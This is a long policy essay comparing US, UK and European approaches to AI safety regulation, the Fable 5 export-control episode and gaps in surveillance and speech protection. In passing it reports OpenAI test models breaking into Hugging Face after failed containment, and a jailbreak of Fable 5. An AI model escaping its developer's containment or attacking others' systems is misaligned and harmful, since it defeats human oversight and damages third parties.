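In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a sceptical alternative, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They expected it to transform society over decades and remain a tool that people can control. If so, they argued, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press are far more important than catastrophic risks, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

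Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, a "speculative" risk. They meant that the true risk may be zero, and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, when astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, it was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of AI risk, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base them on.

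They accept that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or bioweapons, but they think governments should mostly respond with resilience, which means making society better able to prevent and absorb damage from any source. For instance, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers' requests, and hospitals and power grids could get help finding weaknesses in their software. The alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argued that this would delay access by only a few months, because freely downloadable models are that close behind the best ones. Governments would then need ever stricter controls to keep limiting access.

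The follow-up lists three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses the normal process of government. The blocking power Amodei proposes would restrict people before harm has occurred, but it would not bypass the normal process, because Congress would have to approve it. Whether it would burden someone other than the wrongdoer depends on the risk. If a terrorist misuses a model, the developer is not the main wrongdoer, but if the model itself attacks a stranger's computers, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker against rules on loss of control than against rules on misuse.

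The summer's incidents also weakened one of their arguments. In 2025 they wrote that a system would have to prove itself in less critical settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so the testing itself caused the harm. The rest of their case holds up better. OpenAI could have prevented the breach with stronger containment, which fits their view that misbehaving models are an engineering problem.

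Narayanan still doubts that AI is about to improve itself explosively. In a September 2026 note on Substack, he pointed out that many companies where AI now writes nearly all the code release software only moderately faster and still need human engineers. But he made an exception for a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without enough human oversight. He considers that loop a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power or thresholds of harm. Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent something similar.

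Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, as do most people worried about catastrophe. When they published the follow-up, they had not yet seen concrete federal action on any of the three.

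## The view that regulators should not get broad new powers over AI

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose extraordinary government powers over AI mainly because they doubt that AI is an extraordinary danger. Civil libertarians object that, even if the danger is real, officials will use such powers for purposes that have little to do with safety. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain AI companies but had set few clear limits on the government's own power to punish them.

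Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against online safety regulators around the world, goes further than Londoño, who would accept a law that applied only to significant risks and put firm limits on the regulator. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Byrne (2026) wrote that there is no evidence AI will destroy humanity. He also called the state probably the worst possible custodian of powerful technology for publishing and analysing data, and linked the remark to an article on the Stasi, East Germany's secret police.

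### Code and answers as speech

American governments need a strong justification to restrict speech, so AI models would be harder to restrict if they counted as speech. In the 1990s, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, helped establish that software can count as speech. The federal government was using export controls to restrict encryption programs, and courts recognised that code conveys ideas as well as making a machine work. EFF now applies the same reasoning to AI models.

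A model's answers are harder to classify, because no person wrote them. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, offers two responses to this problem. The first is that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so a reader has rights even if the model has none. The second is that a company makes expressive choices, much as an editor does, when it selects training data and decides how its model should behave.

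Other people on the political right disagree. Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots get far weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not a modern public square. He would let legislatures require age checks and parental oversight. A commentary in *Fortune* (2026) adds that technology companies have used the First Amendment for years to avoid legal accountability.

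The speech argument is much stronger for a chatbot's opinion of a politician than for an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers. Nobody has a free speech right to hack, so the argument is weak against rules that require developers to contain their models. Instructions for making a pathogen are a harder case because they are speech that can also be used to kill people.

The argument could also block rules that many of its supporters want. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that even laws requiring companies to publish information, such as California's SB 53, can face First Amendment challenges. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, accepts this consequence, calling it "the hard tradeoff" of the First Amendment in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He would regulate the leading companies as organisations rather than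 regulate their models.

### Words that leave officials a choice

If a legislature writes "harm", "safety" or "accuracy" into a law without defining it, an official decides what counts. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. EFF (2026) and its allies objected that the commission would judge which AI answers are accurate enough. They called this a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it happens.

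They also warned that the vague wording would allow jawboning. A company that cannot tell what a rule requires has good reason to ask the officials who enforce it and do what they prefer, and nobody outside those conversations would know why the model's answers had changed.

The FTC proposal is part of a wider effort. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) describe a year in which the federal government tried to dictate models' values through executive orders, purchasing rules and legal action. The administration behind this effort itself complains about censorship, so distrust of official discretion does not depend on which party is in power.

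Regulatory powers also outlast the governments that ask for them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that Trump's officials had mocked the Biden-era idea that the government should review powerful models before release, then took it up themselves in 2026. A voter who trusts today's officials to define an "unsafe" model should therefore also consider who might replace them. But this concern applies to every government power, including the power to arrest people, so it supports narrow definitions and expiry dates but is a poor reason to refuse a power altogether.

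The last argument is that officials tend to exempt the state. Many data and AI laws do this openly, through national security exemptions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more aggressive example. According to EFF, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened to cut it off from government agencies and contractors. EFF reported that one court had blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction, while the Fortune commentary reported in May that a court had so far upheld the designation.

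In *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, Huddleston (2026) concludes that the government's own use of AI needs limits and that Congress should address agencies' purchases from data brokers. Her proposals would restrict surveillance without giving anyone new power over AI models, so opponents of broad new regulatory powers can consistently support them.

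### The directive against Fable 5

The best recent test of these arguments began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

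At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

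The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials can send one without the public consultation that new regulations normally require. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) called the legal framework plausible but noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

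The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet its order applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the regulation nor the statute clearly establishes that using a model is an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself.

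Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

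Commerce did not explain its specific security concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's account that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays a Politico account of tense calls between Amodei and senior officials, one of whom described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

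Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no developer could release a new frontier model, because no one knows how to make safeguards that nobody can get around.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, a fact Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. But when Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration.

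Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Based on the public evidence, officials had found a real flaw but greatly overestimated how much it mattered.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right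 to reimpose the controls.

Some of the evidence suggests retaliation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request that month, which suggests a broader worry about cyberattacks. Officials ordered Anthropic to act and only asked OpenAI, but Anthropic was the only one of the two that had already released its model to the public. The motive is unclear from the public record, and a process in which officials published their reasons would have made it easier to judge.

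In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for Cato the day after the order, Frazier (2026) made the civil-libertarian complaint that the public learned of the decision from Anthropic, no developer could have foreseen it, its legal authority was doubtful, and similar models from other companies were left alone. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes formal licensing of the kind the Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines, but thinks it would at least have required technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal.

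The episode is strong evidence that officials will stretch a vague power, but weaker evidence against passing an AI safety law, because officials acted without one. Both Cato writers and Anthropic concluded that Congress should legislate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes the most specific safeguards. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit would not have helped Fable 5, which was back after 19 days, but a written finding might have, because Anthropic could have challenged it. Congress would also have to limit the use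 of export controls, since officials could otherwise keep using them to avoid the new procedure.

The administration has not become much more open since then. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it still had not released its framework for frontier models by 13 October.

### The comparison with "trust and safety"

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for deciding what people may post and removing the rest. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) claims that AI safety is growing the way trust and safety did, with supposedly neutral experts using government ties and alarming stories to become overseers of a new technology. The Foundation is a partisan group that campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and its evidence is mostly links between people and institutions.

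Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting rules for AI. The Foundation says he had earlier "lobbied for censorship of Donald Trump on Facebook". By its own description, though, his 2021 submission to Facebook's Oversight Board listed alternatives to either banning Trump or simply restoring his account, such as delaying his posts or limiting how often he could publish. Facebook had already suspended Trump, so these measures would have let him say more than he could at the time, though they would still have restricted a politician's lawful speech.

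The Foundation also mentions that Ovadya was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund. It blames a dashboard the Fund created for falsely labelling Americans as Russian bots, but his fellowship does not make him responsible for the dashboard.

The other main target is METR, the evaluator that estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The Foundation objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which the Foundation says gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither point bears on whether METR's tests are accurate. Better questions are who pays evaluators and whether they can publish results that embarrass a developer.

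The comparison is more convincing when it is about the work itself. The OpenAI programme that Ovadya advised dealt with how AI assistants should handle public figures and disputed viewpoints, which is close to content moderation. Byrne expects Amodei's embedded evaluators to behave like the groups that pressed platforms and advertisers over online speech, but with access to companies' internal systems. He responded to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors by saying that speech is a constitutional right and accounting fraud is not.

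That reply would be decisive if the evaluators judged a model's political opinions. Under Amodei's proposal, they would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess a model's "alignment", roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. The first two tasks have little to do with speech. "Alignment" is vaguer and could come to include a model's opinions, so a law creating these evaluators should bar them from judging lawful viewpoints.

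### Power that stays with the companies

The main objection to regulatory restraint is that if the state does not set the rules, a few companies will decide what models may say, who may use them and whether they will help with surveillance. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* makes this point about the company's refusal to help spy on Americans. A new chief executive or board could quietly change the contracts, and the public would have no recourse. Anthropic has already weakened its safety policy, and one of its founders explained that "unilateral commitments" made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

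Supporters of restraint can answer that a company has less power than a state. Anthropic can refuse a customer, but the customer may then go to a competitor, which Anthropic cannot fine or forbid to sell. The government used one letter to remove Fable 5 from the market for everyone. But this answer depends on real competition, and Byrne himself describes Anthropic and OpenAI as the largest AI companies "by some distance".

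A better answer to surveillance is to pass laws that bind the government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list high-risk government uses of AI and prohibit them by default. A president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed plan and win Congress's approval. People would then no longer depend on a company's conscience, and no regulator would gain power over what models say.

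Laws of that kind would do nothing about a developer that fails to contain its own models, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the usual libertarian answer as enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Existing law mostly works after the damage, and voluntary standards depend on the same companies whose conduct is in question. Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) nevertheless welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading developers as "in many ways a positive step". That is hard to reconcile with his warning in July that companies which decline "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation.

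After the November elections, Londoño predicted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a presidential veto would push Congress towards lighter rules. But a bill to stop presidents from using export controls as the current president did in June would face the same threat.

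## What AI safety laws say about surveillance, privacy and speech

The frontier AI laws in California and New York contain almost nothing on surveillance, personal data or speech, so the claim that AI safety rules do not deal with existing harms is true of them. The claim is mostly false of the European Union's AI Act when it comes to surveillance, although the Act's broadest duties on police software do not apply until December 2027. On the suppression of lawful speech, the claim is close to true everywhere.

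### How California and New York define a catastrophe

Every developer that SB 53 covers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan and follow it. How far these duties extend depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text, under which a risk has to pass two tests:

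- Scale: a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, and the model must have materially contributed.
- Type: in that incident the model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, for a human, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

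The law excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify, including those arising from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form and from "lawful activity of the federal government".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost exactly the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for safety plans and public reports as identical too, except that New York requires the plan "in detail". Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

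The definition leaves out cases like this hypothetical one. A county sheriff in California licenses a frontier model and connects it to licence-plate scans, public social media posts and phone-location records that the office bought from a broker. A deputy asks for everyone who attended three recent protests against the sheriff. The model returns 40,000 names, with home addresses and employers. Deputies visit some of the people on the list, and a few lose their jobs.

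The search fails the scale test because nobody died or was seriously injured, and even if a court counted lost wages as lost property, the total would be far below $1 billion. It would fail the type test even if deputies had raided the wrong houses and seriously injured 60 people, because the model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a human directed it throughout. Lowering California's threshold from 50 people to one would therefore not bring the search within the law.

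If a federal agency had lawfully run the same search, the exclusion for federal activity would also apply. The duties also bind the company that trained the model, not the office that used it. Neither law would apply if the sheriff phoned a social network and persuaded it to make the protesters' posts less visible.

The provision closest to this subject requires a developer to publish a frontier model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on how customers may use it, before releasing the model. A company that forbids mass surveillance must therefore disclose that restriction, but the law doesn't require it to have one. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's own safety plan, so a false claim about surveillance would fall under consumer protection law.

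Legislators chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed SB 1047 and described its approach as "very light-touch". Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The RAISE Act also provides that its duties add to those in other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies. The narrow definition therefore leaves the protesters' existing rights intact, but they have to rely on other laws for protection.

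### What other state laws add

Californians are covered by more AI laws than most Americans. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that the state enacted more than a dozen in the autumn of 2025, including SB 53. Another, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which are programs that people talk to as they would to a friend. Since January 2026, operators of these chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Users injured by a violation can sue.

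The state's privacy laws are older. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, as amended, lets residents see and delete the data that larger businesses hold about them, stop its sale, and limit the use of sensitive details such as precise location. The Delete Act of 2023 lets them ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. A 2015 law on electronic communications generally requires state and local police to get a warrant before forcing a company to hand over messages or location records.

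These laws would help some of the people on the sheriff's list, since those who had used the Delete Act might no longer have been in the broker's files. But the consumer privacy law binds businesses, not the sheriff, and the warrant law deals with records that police compel a company to produce, whereas the sheriff bought them. California has regulated both the companies that sell data and the police, but left a gap when police buy data from those companies.

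New York's protection is patchier. Its companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The RAISE Act likewise gives individuals no right to sue. The state's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires businesses to keep private information reasonably secure, and a 2024 law restricts the collection of data from people under 18. These laws would do little for an adult protester whose location a broker had lawfully collected and sold. A federal law overriding state AI laws could also remove the chatbot rules, depending on its wording.

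### What the British institute leaves out

Britain has no frontier AI law, and ministers can change the AI Security Institute's remit by announcement. In February 2025 they dropped bias and freedom of speech from the remit and directed the institute towards weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. They also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

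The government still prioritised some existing harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have many victims. It chose harms that criminals cause and dropped those that usually come from employers, public bodies and platforms. State surveillance was not among the priorities, and it would have been an awkward subject for an institute that works closely with the security services.

People can reasonably disagree about whether dropping freedom of speech was a loss. Researchers who wanted the government to test whether models treat political views fairly lost a possible source of support, while people who fear official censorship may be relieved that a security body has no mandate to judge opinions. The institute's staff have continued to study how chatbots change people's political views, but that work doesn't cover the removal of speech.

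The institute cannot make or enforce rules, so the public lost some research but no legal protection through the change. That protection comes from data protection and equality law, Ofcom's powers over platforms, and the courts. The Joint Committee on Human Rights plainly did not think this protection was enough when it called for an AI bill in 2026.

### The European bans

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, other provisions set conditions for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and a separate chapter deals with general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes legislators made in July 2026. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent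 of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras. AlgorithmWatch gives Clearview AI and PimEyes as examples. Both let a customer upload a photograph and find other pictures of the same person. Future of Privacy Forum's series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban applies when someone assembles the database, before any facial recognition takes place. The ban does not cover police who collect pictures of one named suspect, since that is not indiscriminate scraping, and it does not extend to voices.

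Another ban covers social scoring, the use of AI to rate people over time by their behaviour or personality. It applies to companies as well as governments, but only if the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or out of proportion to what the person did. A city would probably break the rule if it used parking fines to allocate school places. The ban doesn't stop a bank from using someone's repayment history to decide on a loan, though the Act treats such credit scoring as high-risk.

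The ban on live biometric identification has the most exceptions. It stops police from using cameras to identify people in public places as they pass, unless this is strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
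- find a person suspected of one of the crimes on a list, which includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed its own law permitting the practice. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if the application fails they must stop and delete everything. They may search only for the targeted person, and cannot make a decision with legal consequences based on a match alone.

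No American frontier law has restrictions like these. But a camera looking for one suspect has to scan the face of everyone who walks past, so a search for one person can put thousands under surveillance. The rules on police use also do not cover the whole EU. They rest on the EU's data protection powers, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Because of older opt-outs from EU policing law, they do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part.

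This ban covers only law enforcement, so a shop that runs live facial recognition at its entrance is governed by the general data protection law instead. Article 5 also forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and inferring the emotions of staff or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may not use people's faces or bodies to sort them by race, religion or politics, but the text exempts some sorting of biometric data by police.

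### The national security exemption

The Act does not apply to AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by intelligence agencies or by private contractors. An intelligence agency could therefore run live facial recognition across a city without the approval that the police would need, unless national law required agencies to get approval.

The EU AI Act's national security exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, which limits the harm it can do. The Future of Privacy Forum cites European Commission guidelines under which a company that sells the same identification system to police and intelligence services must make it comply with the Act. This limit doesn't help with systems that an intelligence agency builds for itself, which the public is least likely to hear about.

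The AI Act also leaves data protection law unchanged, so a practice that Article 5 permits may still be illegal under that law. But neither the Act nor general data protection law applies to national security. Someone who thinks a spy agency has misused AI has to rely on national surveillance law and human rights law, as they would have before the Act.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The wrongful arrest in Detroit began when software matched a man's old licence photograph to recorded shop footage. Article 5 would not have stopped a European force from making such a match, because the photograph was not scraped from the web and the search was not live. The Act treats identification from recordings as a high-risk use. Police will not be allowed to arrest someone based solely on the software's output, and for many searches they will need approval from a court or another authority. They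 will not need that approval when they use the software to identify a suspect for the first time, as in the Detroit case. The man's main protection would have been the rule against relying only on the match.

Europeans do not have that protection under the AI Act yet. The high-risk rules for policing, hiring, credit and similar uses were due to apply in August 2026. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends several earlier ones at once, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July, just over a week before the original deadline. The current dates appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

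| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original Article 5 bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as policing, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

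The official reasons for the delay were that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply and that many countries had not set up their authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, supports the point about standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

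The legislators maintained that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That is true of the protection people will eventually get, but someone the police wrongly identify in 2027 will not have it. Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the omnibus delayed them without fixing this. Both criticisms are fair, because the delay leaves people unprotected for another 16 months and companies will then face largely the same burden.

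The omnibus retreated in some areas, but it also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed for the purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images because their makers did not build in adequate safeguards. The Commission's proposal had not changed Article 5, and members of the European Parliament and several governments pushed for the addition. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so an AI law now covers the tools behind the deepfake threats that Harris described in 2023.

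Another change loosens a privacy rule to help organisations detect discrimination. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and political opinions, but a company may need such data to find out whether its software discriminates. The original Act let the makers of high-risk systems process it for this purpose. The omnibus extends the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to the makers and users of other AI. They must show that no other data would do, not share the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Someone who wants governments to address documented harms first could support this change because it helps detect discrimination, or oppose it because it weakens privacy.

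### The sheriff's search in Europe

If a European police force compiled the sheriff's list of protesters, the bans in Article 5 would probably not apply, because the force would be using location records rather than faces and identifying who had attended a protest rather than predicting who would commit a crime. If the search formed part of a criminal investigation, it would probably count as high-risk profiling. The force would also have given a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose, which can make the force subject to the duties of a system's maker, including risk management and human oversight. Those duties start in December 2027.

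The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is also much broader than California's. It includes any case where an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving the system, directly or indirectly leads to a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody dies.

Even so, older law would provide most of the protection. A 2016 directive on police data, which already applies whether or not the police use AI, lets them process information that reveals political opinions only when this is strictly necessary. A list of people who dislike the sheriff would be very hard to justify. This supports the argument that legislators should deal with surveillance in surveillance law. The AI Act adds checks on the software, but it would not strengthen a country's weak rule on police data. Neither law would apply if an intelligence agency ran the search exclusively for national security.

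### Fundamental rights in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The legal definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, so the text of Europe's frontier rules covers privacy and free expression as well as weapons.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

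The developer must also look for other systemic risks. Under the Code, this includes considering threats to fundamental rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The developer then decides whether any of these threats is serious enough to count as a systemic risk. If it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk to privacy, it does not have to run the full assessment it would run for bioweapons.

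The Act's definition of systemic risk makes that conclusion easier to reach, because such a risk has to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Helping an amateur make a pathogen may well meet that test. Much weaker software can leak personal data or compile a file on someone, so a developer could argue that these risks are not systemic, however many people they affect. The argument would be less convincing for the sheriff's search, where a better model makes it practical to combine millions of scattered records.

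The Code therefore covers fundamental rights, but more weakly than the four named risks. Signing it does not prove that a developer has complied with the Act. According to the European Parliament note, only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The AI Office, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, could still challenge a developer that dismissed a privacy risk too quickly.

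### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included Britain, the United States and the EU. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a broader subject than that of the other instruments. As a treaty, it binds only the governments that ratify it, not companies. It required at least five ratifications, including three by Council members, before it could take effect.

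A government that ratifies the convention must apply it to its own public authorities and to private companies that act for them. A police force would have to respect privacy and equality when it used AI, and people whose rights it violated must have access to an effective remedy. These rules would cover both the sheriff and a contractor that ran the search on the sheriff's behalf.

For all other companies, a government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. This clause was a compromise, because the United States and some other countries had wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. Two countries can therefore ratify the same convention and give people very different protection against a data broker, for example if one passes a strict law and the other declares that its existing rules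 are enough.

The convention excludes national defence altogether. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The AI Act's exemption has no such condition, but the convention's clause is only slightly better because governments already have to obey international human rights law. The convention has no court of its own and no fines, and relies on the parties to report on their progress and review it together.

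### Speech

The AI Act leaves the liability of online platforms to the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online content. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to classify the systems that recommend posts on the largest social networks as high-risk, but the final Act left them off the high-risk list. The Act's ban on manipulative AI protects people from software that distorts their decisions, but it would not help someone whose lawful post had been removed.

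A good reason to keep AI safety regulators away from moderation is that an official with the power to decide that a platform's filter removes too much could also decide that it removes too little. Supporters of the restraint position would therefore regard the lack of moderation rules in these laws as a protection. They could point to China, whose AI rules address speech largely to restrict it.

The same reasoning does not justify omitting rules on official pressure, because a legislature could restrain the state without giving any regulator power over content. It could require officials to publish every informal request to delete a post or change a chatbot's answers. None of these instruments contains such a rule. The First Amendment and European human rights law offer some protection, but speakers can use it only if they find out that an official was involved.

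The table is current as of December 2026. "Binding" means that an enforceable duty covers at least part of the subject or, for the convention, that a treaty obligation does. "Exempt" means that the text or official remit expressly excludes something, and "silent" means that no operative provision deals with the subject. Other laws may still apply where an instrument is silent.

| Instrument | State surveillance | Commercial data collection | Official pressure on speech | Platforms' own moderation |
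|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding on police, with the high-risk rules from December 2027; exempt for national security | Binding on face scraping and some scoring; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, if the developer finds a systemic risk | Voluntary, if the developer finds a systemic risk | Silent | Silent |
| California's SB 53 | Exempt for lawful federal activity; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
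| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Exempt for lawful federal activity; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| UK AI Security Institute's remit | Silent | Silent | Exempt | Exempt |
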